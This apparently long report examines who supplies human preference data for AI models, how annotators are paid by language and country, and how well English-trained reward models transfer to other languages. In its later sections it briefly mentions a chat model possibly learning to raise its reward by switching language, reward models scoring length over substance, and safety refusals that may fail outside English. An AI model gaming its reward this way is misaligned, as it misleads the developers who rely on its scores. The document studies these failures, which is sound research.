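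Job advertisements provide only limited evidence about annotators. If a vendor advertises for fluent Bengali speakers to compare chatbot answers, the advertisement shows that some customer wanted Bengali judgments at that time, but not how many people the vendor hired, which model the work was for, or whether the comparisons were used for training or only for testing. Advertisements also overrepresent roles that are hard to fill. A vendor that already has thousands of English-speaking annotators has little need to advertise for more, so a count of advertisements by language could make the workforce look more multilingual than it is.

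Readers also can't learn much about annotators from the vendor's name. Scale AI supplied the annotators for both the General and Code parts of HelpSteer3-Preference. Although both parts involved English tasks, the two workforces were very different, because the General part called for general annotators and the Code part for experienced software engineers.

Some basic facts about current practice are therefore unknown for every model family in Chalkidis's survey. Outsiders cannot tell how many people compared answers for GPT-5 or Claude 4, whether they judged in their first language, or whether any of them worked in Swahili or Urdu. Large companies have customers in most countries and a commercial reason to collect judgments there. But their private data could also be as English-heavy as the public datasets, with models relying on cross-lingual transfer to apply what they learn from it to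 other languages.

### What transparency rules require

Developers could fill these gaps voluntarily, and the Stanford index is meant to make them do so. One indicator in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers the pay, location and protections of the workers behind a model's five largest sources of human-generated data, and another covers the instructions the developer gives them. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's. That average also covers subjects such as environmental impact, so it does not show how companies scored on the indicators about workers.

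A developer could get a perfect score on the worker indicator without disclosing its workers' languages. The index has a separate indicator for language, but it covers all the text used to build a model, and preference data is a tiny share of that text. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons averaged about 800 tokens each (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 1.1 billion tokens in total, while its pretraining text came to 2 trillion. If Meta had collected every comparison in Hindi instead of English, the English share of all the text would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

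European Union law has the same weakness. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template for the summary covers every stage of training, including alignment, and groups the data by source, such as public datasets, web crawls, user data and synthetic data. Developers must describe the languages only for the training data as a whole. They can fill in the template correctly without revealing how many annotators they used, where those annotators live or what languages they speak. The Act also requires developers to keep more detailed technical documentation, including how they obtained and selected their data, but they have to give this only to regulators who request it, not to the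 public.

California has had a comparable law, AB 2013, since January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of data points and, for labelled data, the types of label. A developer could satisfy the last requirement by describing the label as "human preference between two answers", and the law does not require a description of the people who applied it.

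China regulates annotation work more directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to write clear labelling rules, train their annotators and check samples of the work. During an inspection, regulators can require a provider to explain its labelling rules and the source, scale and type of its training data. Chinese officials may therefore know more than any outside researcher about how Qwen's or DeepSeek's annotators work. But the measures do not require providers to publish this information, and they do not mention the annotators' languages.

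## Why does the labour market favour English?

Most preference comparisons exist because an AI developer paid for them, so their languages depend on what developers want to buy and whom data vendors can hire. Both factors favour English, but how much each one matters varies by language. Tamil has tens of millions of speakers, and vendors advertise jobs for them at a few dollars an hour, so the main obstacle seems to be that developers don't order much Tamil data. For a language with a few thousand speakers, vendors may find hardly anyone to hire.

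### What developers want to buy

Developers have a reason to serve their paying customers first. They publish little about revenue by language, but a subscriber in a rich country probably brings in more than one in a poor country, and many programmers and office workers use English at work even if they speak another language at home. A developer that spends in proportion to revenue will buy far more English data than the number of English speakers would suggest.

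The available prompts also favour English. The cheapest are those that users have already typed, such as the volunteered ChatGPT conversations behind Nvidia's multilingual data. Wang and colleagues suggest that users may have expected little of early 2023 models in languages other than English, and so asked for simpler things. If so, the data Nvidia paid for in 2024 still reflects people's low expectations of earlier chatbots in languages such as Korean.

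English data is also more likely to improve test scores. Wang and colleagues report their headline results on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which are both in English. A thousand extra Polish comparisons might make a model noticeably better for people in Poland without changing either score, so a team that wants to show progress has more reason to buy a thousand English ones.

The labour market also favours English because engineers have to read the annotations they buy. Nvidia's team searched annotators' written justifications for English words such as "accurate", "confusing" and "concise" to find out why they preferred one answer. They found words about correctness in 49% of all justifications and 42% of the multilingual ones. One word list covered the whole dataset because every annotator had written the justifications in English. If the annotators had used their own languages, the team would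 have needed 13 more lists and people to check them.

Nvidia told annotators in its guidelines that it was reasonable to assume the user is fluent in English. When an answer came in the wrong language, annotators deducted points on a five-point scale for clarity, typically two for an English answer to a Chinese prompt and four for a Japanese one. The assumption may be fair for the people who shared their ChatGPT conversations in 2023, but someone who reads only Chinese can't use either answer.

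Developers are also spending more on specialists. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* is only a rough indicator of the market, because it covers advertised rates rather than actual earnings and comes from a job board that earns commission on some sign-ups. In early December 2026, the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) lists 350 open roles, with a median of $60 an hour. English appears on the board more often than any other language.

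Specialist work probably makes the labour market favour English more, because a medical project in Tamil needs doctors who read technical Tamil confidently. Indian medical schools teach mostly in English, so a cardiologist in Chennai may find it easier to judge a technical answer in English than in Tamil. But a less common language can also count as a specialism. AFP, the French news agency, reports that judging the answers of better models takes more specialised knowledge, and it lists less common languages alongside mathematics and chemistry.

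### Whom vendors can hire

Nvidia needed two vendors for one dataset. Scale AI handled the three English parts, and Translated, a translation company, handled the 13 other languages. A developer that works only in English can manage with one contract and one system of quality control. Adding languages may mean finding a second vendor whose annotators behave differently, as Translated's did when they chose milder verdicts.

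Vendors hire in only some countries. Outlier, Scale AI's freelance platform, reports in *Become the expert that AI learns from* that it has more than 900,000 people in 52 countries, roughly a quarter of the world's total. It has paid them over $600 million, an average of less than $700 each, so most of them have probably done very little work. The pool of active annotators in any one language may be much smaller than the platform's size suggests.

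Vendors don't always recruit in the country where most speakers of a language live. Outlier's advertisement *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?* is for residents of the United States, Canada and Britain. An advertisement for Igbo writers from Scale AI gives preference to people in the United States, although the great majority of Igbo speakers live in Nigeria. Emigrants and their children can judge grammar, but they may disagree with people in Enugu or Chengdu about whether a young adult with a first job should leave the parents' home.

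Annotators usually have to know English, whatever language they judge. DataAnnotation's advertisement for multilingual work, *Train AI to Speak Your Language*, requires fluency in English and at least one other language. Researchers have long required English too. *Crossmodal-3600* (2022), a collection of image captions in 36 languages, required every annotator to be proficient in English because the instructions were in English. When the team could not find native speakers of a low-resource language, the annotators were usually linguists with advanced knowledge of it.

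Nvidia required annotators to write careful English as well as read it, even when they were judging answers in Vietnamese. Besides a short justification of the final choice, its guidelines required 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each answer, in complete sentences without spelling or grammatical errors. The total was 110 to 550 words per task.

Payment methods also limit who can do the work. Outlier's advertisements mostly offer payment through PayPal or Airtm, an online dollar account, and some also offer American bank transfers. This excludes fluent speakers who can't use any of these services. It is hard to say how many there are, but they are unlikely to be spread evenly across languages.

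Some languages do have a shortage of available annotators. According to *Rethinking Annotation* (2022), hiring native speakers can mean travelling to remote places and working with older people who have little experience of computers. The paper tested whether people learning a language could label text instead. The learners were nearly as accurate as native speakers, especially on easier tasks, and models trained on their labels reached 94% of the performance of models trained on correct ones. But learners took 13 to 15 minutes per session, while native speakers took eight. Preference comparisons are also harder for learners than labelling tasks with a correct answer, because a learner can understand all the grammar in a reply and still miss that it would sound rude to an older relative.

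### What annotators earn

Pay varies widely between projects, even for similar work. Annotators for Community Alignment earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country, according to Zhang and colleagues. The Canadian developer Cohere paid 30 Canadian dollars (about 22 US dollars) for comparing multilingual answers in *Aya Model* (2024), and described this as its standard rate for highly complex tasks. It paid the same for correcting machine translations in *Aya Dataset* (2024). In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023), people who graded models' output in several languages earned $14 to $30 an hour, depending on their location and experience.

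Academic projects in poorer countries often pay much less. None of the following collected preference comparisons, but they hired from the same populations:

- *HateDay* (2024) paid $5 to $24 an hour, after tax, for labelling hate speech, depending on country, education and experience.
- *Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding* (2024) paid about $6 an hour, close to what people with a master's degree earn in Ethiopia.
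- *CrossNews-UA* (2025) based its rates on Ukraine's minimum wage, then $1.12 an hour.
- *GENDIS* (2026) paid by the day: about $4.40 in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya. Over an eight-hour day, the Indian rate would be 55 cents an hour.

Comparing advertisements for similar jobs helps separate the effect of language from the effect of country. Outlier has many of these. Its *Tamil (India) Freelance Writer* and *Fluent in Dutch?* both describe reading text in the language and ranking a model's answers, although the Dutch one is also aimed at people with scientific knowledge. *Fluent in Finnish?* and *Fluent in Malay?* follow the same pattern. For English, Outlier has *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, aimed at US residents, and two other advertisements, one for people in India and one for six rich English-speaking countries. Scale AI's *AI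 Training for Thai Writers* is especially useful because it gives two rates for the same job.

| Language of the work | Where the annotator lives | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | India | up to $5.50 |
| English | India | $5.50 before bonuses |
| Thai | Thailand | $5 to $8 |
| Thai | United States | $14 to $21 |
| Malay | Malaysia | up to $11 |
| English | United States | $16.07 before bonuses in one advertisement, $25 on average in another |
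| Mandarin | United States, Canada, Britain | up to $20 |
| Dutch | Netherlands | up to $30 |
| Finnish | Finland | up to $30 |

Some of these figures are maximums and others are base rates or averages, so small differences between them aren't meaningful. The large differences correspond to the annotator's country. A Thai speaker in the United States can earn nearly three times as much as one in Thailand, and the gap between US and Indian base rates for English is almost the same. The gap can be smaller between richer countries. Business Insider found Scale AI offering Spanish writers $18.50 an hour in Spain and up to $25 in the United States.

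These advertisements don't support the idea that bilingual people move to English because it pays better than their own language. In India, Outlier offers about the same for English as for Tamil, and its rates for Dutch and Finnish are higher than its American rates for English. English may still offer steadier work, but the advertisements don't show how many hours people get. An Indian annotator who wants to earn more would do better to move into coding, if qualified, or to find another employer. Inference Jobs' *Language Tasks Jobs* lists openings at xAI for Telugu and Punjabi "AI tutors" at $35 to $45 an hour, available worldwide. Outlier's *Bring Your Voice to AI Training* offers at most $7.50 an hour for Telugu in India, although that job is mostly recording audio and video.

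Pay for English work also varies widely between employers. On AITraining.jobs, the median rate for English roles ranges from $12 an hour on one platform to $160 on another, a wider gap than between any two languages in the table. Pay for the same language can vary even on a single platform. AFP describes Outlier listings for Malay, biology and coding in Spanish at $30 to $50 an hour, while the Malay advertisement in the table offers at most $11.

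The gap between countries has created a black market. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes people with American or European accounts on annotation platforms who hire someone else, usually in a poorer country, to do the tasks, and then split the pay with them. This suggests that the platforms either don't admit some willing workers or pay them much less. A dataset's record of where its annotators live may therefore be wrong, even when the vendor reports it honestly.

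Advertised rates also leave out unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that many annotators in Europe and the United States receive nothing for training, meetings or breaks. One worker spent two hours preparing for a project that never started, and his earnings fell below the national minimum wage.

Unpaid preparation lowers hourly earnings more in languages with little work. If a job pays $20 an hour after two unpaid hours of training, someone who gets 100 hours of tasks earns $19.61 an hour overall, while someone who gets ten hours earns $16.67. A speaker of a rarely requested language therefore has less reason to sign up or to stay until the next project.

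Most annotators have little power to change these terms. According to AFP, the sociologist Antonio Casilli found that they are generally between 18 and 30, live mostly in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education. Some have organised, including annotators in Kenya who founded the Data Labelers Association to press for better pay and conditions. Higher pay would make comparisons from Kenya more expensive, but the next calculation suggests that developers would probably still buy them.

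### What one usable comparison costs

A simple formula brings these factors together:

cost per usable comparison = (w × t × n) / u + F / V

Here w is the hourly wage, t the number of hours one judgment takes, n the number of annotators who judge each pair, and u the share of pairs that pass quality checks. F is the fixed cost of setting up the work in a language, and V is the number of usable comparisons the developer obtains.

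Suppose annotators earn $20 an hour, each judgment takes ten minutes, three annotators judge each comparison, 80% of comparisons are usable, and set-up costs $20,000. Three judgments cost $10, or $12.50 per usable comparison once the discarded ones are counted. Spread over 50,000 usable comparisons, set-up adds 40 cents to each, for a total of $12.90. Spread over 1,000, it adds $20, for a total of $32.50, and lower wages alone could not bring that down to $12.90.

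Set-up means recruiting and testing annotators, preparing prompts and examples, and finding reviewers who can read the language. Meta's team trained all of its Community Alignment annotators, tested their attention and had people audit their written explanations. For an earlier survey in the same project, professional translators put every prompt and answer into four languages.

Developers have a good reason to use English guidelines everywhere, since this spreads much of the fixed set-up cost across all the languages. If Nvidia had spent $20,000 setting up each of its 13 languages separately, set-up would have cost about $32 per multilingual sample and about $118 per Indonesian sample. Nvidia has not published its costs, but a shared English process was presumably much cheaper.

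The labour cost also depends on the other terms. Using one annotator per pair, as in HH-RLHF, would cut it from $12.50 to $4.17, but with more mistakes. If half the pairs in a language ended in ties or failed the checks, so that u fell from 80% to 50%, the labour cost would rise to $20. It would triple if annotators needed half an hour to write several hundred words in a second language.

The next table uses the advertised rates and keeps the example's other assumptions. Its wage cost includes only the annotator's pay, although developers also pay the vendor's margin.

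| Illustrative project | Hourly wage | Usable comparisons | Labour cost each | Set-up cost each | Total each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, United States | $25.00 | 50,000 | $15.63 | $0.40 | $16.03 |
| Coding specialists | $60.00 | 50,000 | $37.50 | $0.40 | $37.90 |
| Tamil, India | $5.50 | 1,000 | $3.44 | $20.00 | $23.44 |
| Tamil, India | $5.50 | 10,000 | $3.44 | $2.00 | $5.44 |
| Finnish, Finland | $30.00 | 1,000 | $18.75 | $20.00 | $38.75 |

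On these assumptions, a Tamil comparison becomes cheaper than an American English one once the developer orders about 1,600 of them. An order of 10,000 would cost around $54,000, or 7% of the $801,000 for the English project. It would also be larger than the multilingual part of Nvidia's dataset. Doubling the Indian wage would add only $3.44 to each comparison. The set-up figure is a guess, but even if it were $200,000, the 10,000 Tamil comparisons would cost $23.44 each, well below the price of coding comparisons.

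Finnish has only about five million speakers, its annotators are expensive, and a developer may never need enough data to bring down the set-up cost per comparison. For a low-resource language in a poor country, wages can be low but set-up costs high, because the vendor has no annotators on its roster and no reviewer to check the first batch.

### Do customers simply want English?

The labour market may favour English because of customer demand rather than a market failure. People who pay for chatbots may mostly want them to work in English, which leads developers to prioritise English and vendors to recruit English speakers.

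For the larger languages, a good deal of evidence suggests that low demand from developers limits the data more than wages or a shortage of workers. If wages were the obstacle, languages with lower-paid annotators would have more data. Nvidia's dataset has roughly 190 samples in Dutch and none in Tamil, although Tamil has about three times as many speakers and Outlier's advertised maximum pay for it is less than a fifth as high. Developers also pay coding specialists $60 an hour, so they can afford Tamil speakers. Workers are available when a developer wants other languages. Meta collected some 154,000 comparisons in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi by paying at least $28 an hour, about five times what Outlier offers in India.

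Developers buy the preference data, and their orders imperfectly reflect what users want. Chat logs understate demand in languages that models handle badly, so a developer that relies on them will buy too little data in those languages. English benchmarks and English-reading engineers also lead developers to order more English data, because both make it more useful to a developer regardless of what its users prefer.

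Revenue also depends on how much people can pay, not just on how many want the product. A hundred million people who can each afford a dollar a month represent less revenue than ten million who can each afford twenty. A developer that follows revenue will serve the second group first, even if both want the product equally. Economists wouldn't necessarily call this a market failure, but it doesn't show that the larger group is content with English.

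The supply explanation fits best for languages with few speakers, few of whom are online and even fewer of whom can write in English. No plausible order from a developer would make data in such a language cheap, and higher wages don't produce new speakers.

A developer could test the explanation that customers prefer English by improving its model in one neglected language and seeing how many people who had been writing to it in English switch. If many did, the old usage figures had understated demand for that language. If almost nobody did, and few new users arrived, the explanation would be much stronger.

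## Do preferences learned from English carry over to other languages?

A developer with almost no Tamil comparisons can still train a chatbot to answer in Tamil, because a reward model trained on English comparisons can also score Tamil text. If those scores are accurate, the shortage of Tamil data matters much less than you would expect from the counts. Their accuracy depends on which quality of an answer the developer wants to measure.

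### Why transfer might work, and where it might fail

A reward model starts from a language model trained on text in many languages. Such a model tends to represent similar content in similar ways, so an English sentence and its Spanish translation produce similar patterns of numbers inside it. From English comparisons, the reward model learns to give high scores to some patterns, such as those of an answer that addresses the question, and low scores to others. A Spanish answer with a similar pattern then gets a similar score, even though the training included no Spanish comparisons.

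This reasoning assumes that a good English answer is still good after translation into Spanish. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, consider that a mild assumption for most tasks but expect transfer to weaken where culture affects the judgment. There are several places where it could fail:

- English comparisons contain no clumsy Finnish, so they can't directly teach a reward model to penalise it.
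- Korean verb endings show how formal a speaker is being, and German has two words for "you". An annotator who reads only English never has to judge these choices.
- An American annotator would rightly prefer an answer that gives 911 as the emergency number, which is wrong in India.
- A chat model might learn to refuse a dangerous request in English but still answer it in another language.
- A reward model might rank answers correctly in every language and yet give higher scores in some languages than in others.

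### Reward models borrowed from another language

Wu and colleagues trained reward models in one language and used them to improve answers in another. For summaries, they had human ratings in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For dialogue, they used OpenAssistant's data in English, Spanish and Russian, because its other languages had too few comparisons. In their simplest method, best-of-n, a model wrote many answers to each prompt and they kept the one with the highest reward.

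Native or advanced speakers of English or Spanish then compared these answers with the same model's ordinary ones. The table gives the share of comparisons that the selected answer won, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task | Language of the answers | English reward model | Spanish reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | English | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| Summaries | Spanish | 67.4% | 69.0% |
| Dialogue | English | 67.6% | 71.4% |
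| Dialogue | Spanish | 52.0% | 56.4% |

The English reward model clearly improved Spanish summaries, but there is no good evidence that it improved Spanish dialogue. Each figure comes from about 100 examples and has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, so the 52.0% win rate that human judges gave its Spanish dialogue is compatible with no effect. LLM judges gave that dialogue higher win rates, 58.0% from GPT-4 and 65.0% from Google's PaLM 2. The paper's headline result, a win rate above 70%, comes from using a Spanish reward model on English dialogue, while most developers need to transfer preferences from English to other languages.

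It is also unclear what the dialogue reward models learned. On held-out Spanish comparisons, the English model picked the preferred answer 68.4% of the time and the Spanish model 67.8%. A rule based only on answer length was right 68.1% of the time. Wu and colleagues found that their reward models agreed with this rule on 72.6% of pairs, so length was probably a good part of what the models used, though not all of it. A preference about length would carry over to any language without reflecting anything about its speakers.

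A reward model trained in a different language from the chat model sometimes worked better than one trained in the same language. When Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning for English summaries, the Vietnamese reward model gave the best result (66.2%, against 61.4% for the English one). They suggest that a reward model learns to score particular words in its own language highly, and a chat model can raise its score by using those words, which it rarely does when writing in another language. Neither the similarity of two languages nor the amount of training data predicted which pairs would work well.

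Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained separate reward models on each version, including the English. They then tested the models on translations of RewardBench, an English benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. In each of the four languages, the English-trained models had a higher average accuracy than the models trained on that language, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points.

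| Accuracy in Chinese (Llama 3.2 base) | Trained on Chinese | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 68.7% | 54.7% |
| Harder chat | 59.9% | 64.0% |
| Safety | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| Reasoning | 52.6% | 79.3% |
| Average | 65.6% | 70.2% |

The English-trained reward model has the higher average despite a large loss on ordinary Chinese chat, where it was barely better than chance. Its lead comes entirely from reasoning, which includes programming and mathematics. If reasoning were excluded, the Chinese-trained version would be ahead by about three points, and by about two with Qwen2.5, the other base model that Hong and colleagues tried.

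The experiment shows that machine translation is a poor way to improve on English data for most of these tasks. It can't show that English judgments are better than Chinese people's, because it includes no judgments by Chinese people. Both reward models learned from the same preferences, and translation errors also affected the Chinese one.

Hong and colleagues offer an explanation for the English advantage. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and measured how much less distinct its internal representations of the five versions had become. Training on English kept the representations closest to those of the original model, while training on Korean made them the least distinct. If transfer depends on knowledge from pretraining, training that disturbs this knowledge less should transfer better. They also used the reward models to choose training pairs for a larger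 chat model. In every language, the pairs chosen by the English reward model worked at least as well as those chosen by the reward model trained in that language. An LLM judged these results, so they are weaker evidence than Wu and colleagues' human comparisons.

### How far accuracy falls

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested about two dozen evaluators on *M-RewardBench*, the translated benchmark described earlier, which covers 23 languages. LLM judges lost 3% of their English accuracy on average and 6% at worst. Reward models that output a single score, and chat models whose DPO training lets them act as reward models, lost more than 8% on average and more than 13% at worst.

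The drop in accuracy also depended on the task. Among the ten best evaluators, accuracy fell by 6.2 points on chat, 5.6 on harder chat, 6.0 on safety and only 2.3 on reasoning. Two of them lost more than 20 points on chat. Strong and weak evaluators also differed widely. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French, while that of Tülu 2, a smaller DPO-trained model, ranged from 57.5% in Persian to 73.6% in German.

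Later models have closed most of this gap. Anugraha and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B, without special training as a judge, scored 89.7% in English and 88.5% across the 23 other languages. A judge trained only on English data reached 91.0% and 88.1%, and one trained on 72 languages reached 90.8% and 89.2%. *CroCo* (2026) likewise found that recent evaluators beat those in the original study. A developer guided by M-RewardBench might now conclude that training on multilingual comparisons adds only about one percentage point.

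Results on the benchmark by Gureja and colleagues don't establish that preferences learned from English carry over to other languages, because the benchmark takes its correct answers from English. Before the team cleaned up the data, native speakers who judged a sample for themselves agreed with the English-derived labels 80.0% of the time in Spanish, 84.1% in Hindi and 86.7% in Indonesian. Most disagreements arose when someone preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team treated these choices as annotation errors and resolved them with the annotators, which raised agreement to between 94% and 98%. This is sensible for testing whether evaluators recognise unsafe answers, but it means the benchmark could not be used to detect a group of speakers who really do want fewer refusals.

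IndoPref, the Indonesian dataset mentioned earlier, is a better check because people judged Indonesian answers directly. Anugraha and colleagues tested pairs of similar judges on it:

| Judge | Trained on English only | Trained on several languages |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Nemotron, 49 billion parameters | 69.6% | 68.4% |
| Anugraha and colleagues' own, 14 billion parameters | 72.7% | 74.1% |

The language of training made little difference, which is evidence that preferences carry over between languages. All four scores are at least 14 points below the same judges' results on M-RewardBench, though some of that gap must come from people disagreeing with one another about Indonesian answers. Nvidia's multilingual data contains very little Indonesian, so its judge had little chance to learn anything specific to the language. These scores therefore don't show what effect training on 10,000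 Indonesian comparisons would have.

Transfer also has limits on tasks with checkable answers, where culture should matter least. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), reinforcement learning on English reasoning tasks improved results in all 17 other languages tested. The average gain in those languages was 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 in English. Results improved by 1.5 points in Swahili and 1.8 in Telugu.

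### Good rankings can hide bad scores

All the accuracy figures above come from comparing two answers in the same language. Many systems also compare a single answer's score with a fixed cut-off, for example to block unsafe answers, and this requires a score of 2 to mean the same thing in Hindi as in English.

Ordinary preference training gives a reward model no reason to satisfy that requirement. Training depends only on the margin between two answers' scores, and those answers are nearly always in one language. If every score in that language is too high by some constant b, the margin stays the same:

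(r(x, A) + b) − (r(x, B) + b) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The predicted choices and the penalty during training don't change. More comparisons of this kind would not determine b, however many languages they covered.

In a hypothetical example, a reward model scores four answers in English and then their exact translations into Ukrainian. It gives every Ukrainian answer seven points too many.

| Answer | Score in English | Score in Ukrainian |
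|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | +4 | +11 |
| Accurate but thin | +1 | +8 |
| Partly wrong | −2 | +5 |
| Harmful | −5 | +2 |

The reward model correctly ranks all six pairs of the four answers in both languages, so its measured accuracy is 100% in each. But a filter that blocks every answer scoring below zero would stop two of the English answers and none of the Ukrainian ones. The harmful Ukrainian answer also scores higher than the accurate but thin English one.

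*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four reward models and four LLM judges on the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. The judges' average scores, on a five-point scale, differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic usually got high scores, while English, French, Italian and Spanish usually got low ones. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less web text (rank correlation −0.81).

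Zhou and colleagues then gave each evaluator one cut-off for all languages, set at the middle of its scores on chat or safety questions. Even for reward models with pairwise accuracy above 90%, the share of answers accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked safety answers correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a loaded question about free speech, it scored the worse answer at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so it accepted only the Ukrainian version.

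The translations may not be perfectly equivalent. Zhou and colleagues describe them as the work of professional human translators, although M-RewardBench started from Google Translate. But bad translation should mostly lower scores, and the scores were highest in languages where translation software tends to be weaker.

Model uncertainty explains only part of the pattern. Languages whose text was harder for the underlying model to predict got higher scores, but a language effect remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for this. Within a single language, less predictable chat answers tended to score lower, not higher.

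How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. The constant cancels in DPO on pairs of Hindi answers, but it can distort the results of a filter with one cut-off for all languages or a system that picks the best answer from candidates in several languages. Zhou and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning could reward a chat model just for switching language, although they did not train a model to test this.

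LLM judges also have trouble comparing answers in different languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) asked them to choose between an English answer and one in another language, and their accuracy depended on which languages were involved. M-Prometheus, a judge built for multilingual use, was the most accurate open model in English but did relatively worse in other languages. The paper suggests this is because M-Prometheus was trained only on comparisons between answers in the same language, which fits the algebra above.

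A developer can subtract each language's average score before applying the cut-off. This would fully correct the hypothetical example, and it reduced the real gaps by 61% on average. The rest remains partly because scores vary more in some languages than in others. The correction also requires software to identify the language correctly, which is hard when a text mixes several.

### Culture, taste and natural phrasing

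Translated benchmarks mostly test whether an answer is correct, safe or responsive. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test of qualities that should depend more on where the user lives. Its 8,576 prompts span ten cultures and cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language such as idioms. An evaluator must pick the best of four answers to each prompt, so guessing would score 25%.

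The best evaluator, a large Qwen3 model, averaged 76.5%, and the best reward model that outputs a single score averaged 73.0%. Evaluators did consistently well on safety and worst on values, where results also varied most between cultures. The values questions come from an international survey.

M-RewardBench scores are a poor predictor of cultural performance. The CARB team trained a chat model with each of 17 reward models and tested the chat models on cultural tasks. M-RewardBench accuracy explained less than 10% of the variation in their scores, while CARB accuracy explained more than 60%. A team that uses the translated benchmark to choose a reward model could easily pick one that works poorly for users in Thailand or Egypt.

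CARB also shows that some evaluators reward surface features. The researchers changed the central cultural fact in some answers. In others, they kept the fact but rephrased the text, removed the culture's name or translated the answer. The best models' scores moved most when the fact changed, while weaker models' scores moved more with the other edits.

In a separate test, they kept each prompt in its original language and translated the answers into ten languages. Some reward models gave fairly consistent scores across languages and others varied a great deal, and the consistency depended on the prompt's language. Two of the models tended to score English answers higher. Zhou and colleagues found that English gets low scores, but they translated the prompt and the answer together, so the two results don't conflict. Some inconsistency is reasonable, because a person who asks a question in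 Arabic has good reason to prefer an Arabic answer to an equally accurate Japanese one.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested whether models can predict people's preferences in creative writing when correctness doesn't help them. It collected 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts after screening out factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors and large differences in length. Annotators had judged one text in each pair to be more creative, stylish or moving. Four standard reward models picked that text 52.7% of the time on average, little better than guessing, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%.

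| Evaluator | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The paper's discussion gives 62.5% as the top bilingual result, but its results show that RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, scored higher in both languages. The 62.5% belongs to the model whose scores were most even across the two languages. The averages for standard reward models are a little doubtful, because two of the four models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

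The standard reward models did no worse in Chinese than in English, so transfer is not their main problem. They seem never to have learned literary preferences in English, which left little to carry over. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did learn something that works in both languages, though it scored 8.5 points lower in Chinese.

The reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B appears in several of these tests. It scored 90.1% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench, and 72.6% on the same languages in CARB, where guessing gives 25%. On Chinese creative writing it scored 51.2%, where guessing gives 50%. A developer who saw only the M-RewardBench score would badly overestimate how well the model judges Chinese text.

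Fluency is hard to study with translated tests because the translations may be unnatural. *I play of the cello* (2026), whose title copies the French way of saying that one plays an instrument, measured whether language models assign higher probability to a language's own constructions than to ones copied from other languages. The models generally did in English, but much less consistently in German, Swedish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. Models trained more on a particular non-English language usually did better in it. The experiment concerns language models in general, so it doesn't show that English preference data causes unnatural phrasing, but it gives developers a reason not to assume that reward models built on language models will detect such phrasing.

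Direct human judgments of how natural the language sounds seem to help. Whitehouse and colleagues found that training on their MENLO comparisons substantially improved LLM judges, which could then help improve a chat model's command of the languages. The judges' ratings still differed from people's, and the experiment doesn't show how well English comparisons alone would have worked.

### Safety outside English

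The ability to recognise unsafe answers seems to transfer fairly well. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the English-trained reward models beat those trained on translations in all eight safety comparisons. Their accuracy was 88 to 89% in Spanish and Italian and 83 to 85% in Korean and Chinese. CARB's consistently high safety scores also support this.

More multilingual training can still help. Anugraha and colleagues tested judges on labelling toxic text in 27 languages. They measured F1, which combines the share of toxic text a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct. With 14 billion parameters, their English-trained judge scored 79.4 and their multilingual one scored 90.2. With four billion, the difference was less than a point. Qwen2.5-14B, an older model similar in size to the larger pair, scored 91.3 without any of this training, so the choice of base model can matter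 as much as the language of the safety data.

Using the same cut-off for every language is a bigger worry. Zhou and colleagues tested this with two further judges on safety questions. The share of answers accepted varied between languages by 19.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini and 32.7 for Qwen3-32B. The judges were usually most lenient in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew and strictest in languages such as English. A company that sets its filter using English examples may therefore let through much more harmful text in Hindi, even if its judge ranks Hindi answers well.

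These studies all test the evaluator. They don't measure how often a finished chat model refuses dangerous requests in each language, which also depends on the model's other safety training and any filters around it.

### Which qualities transfer?

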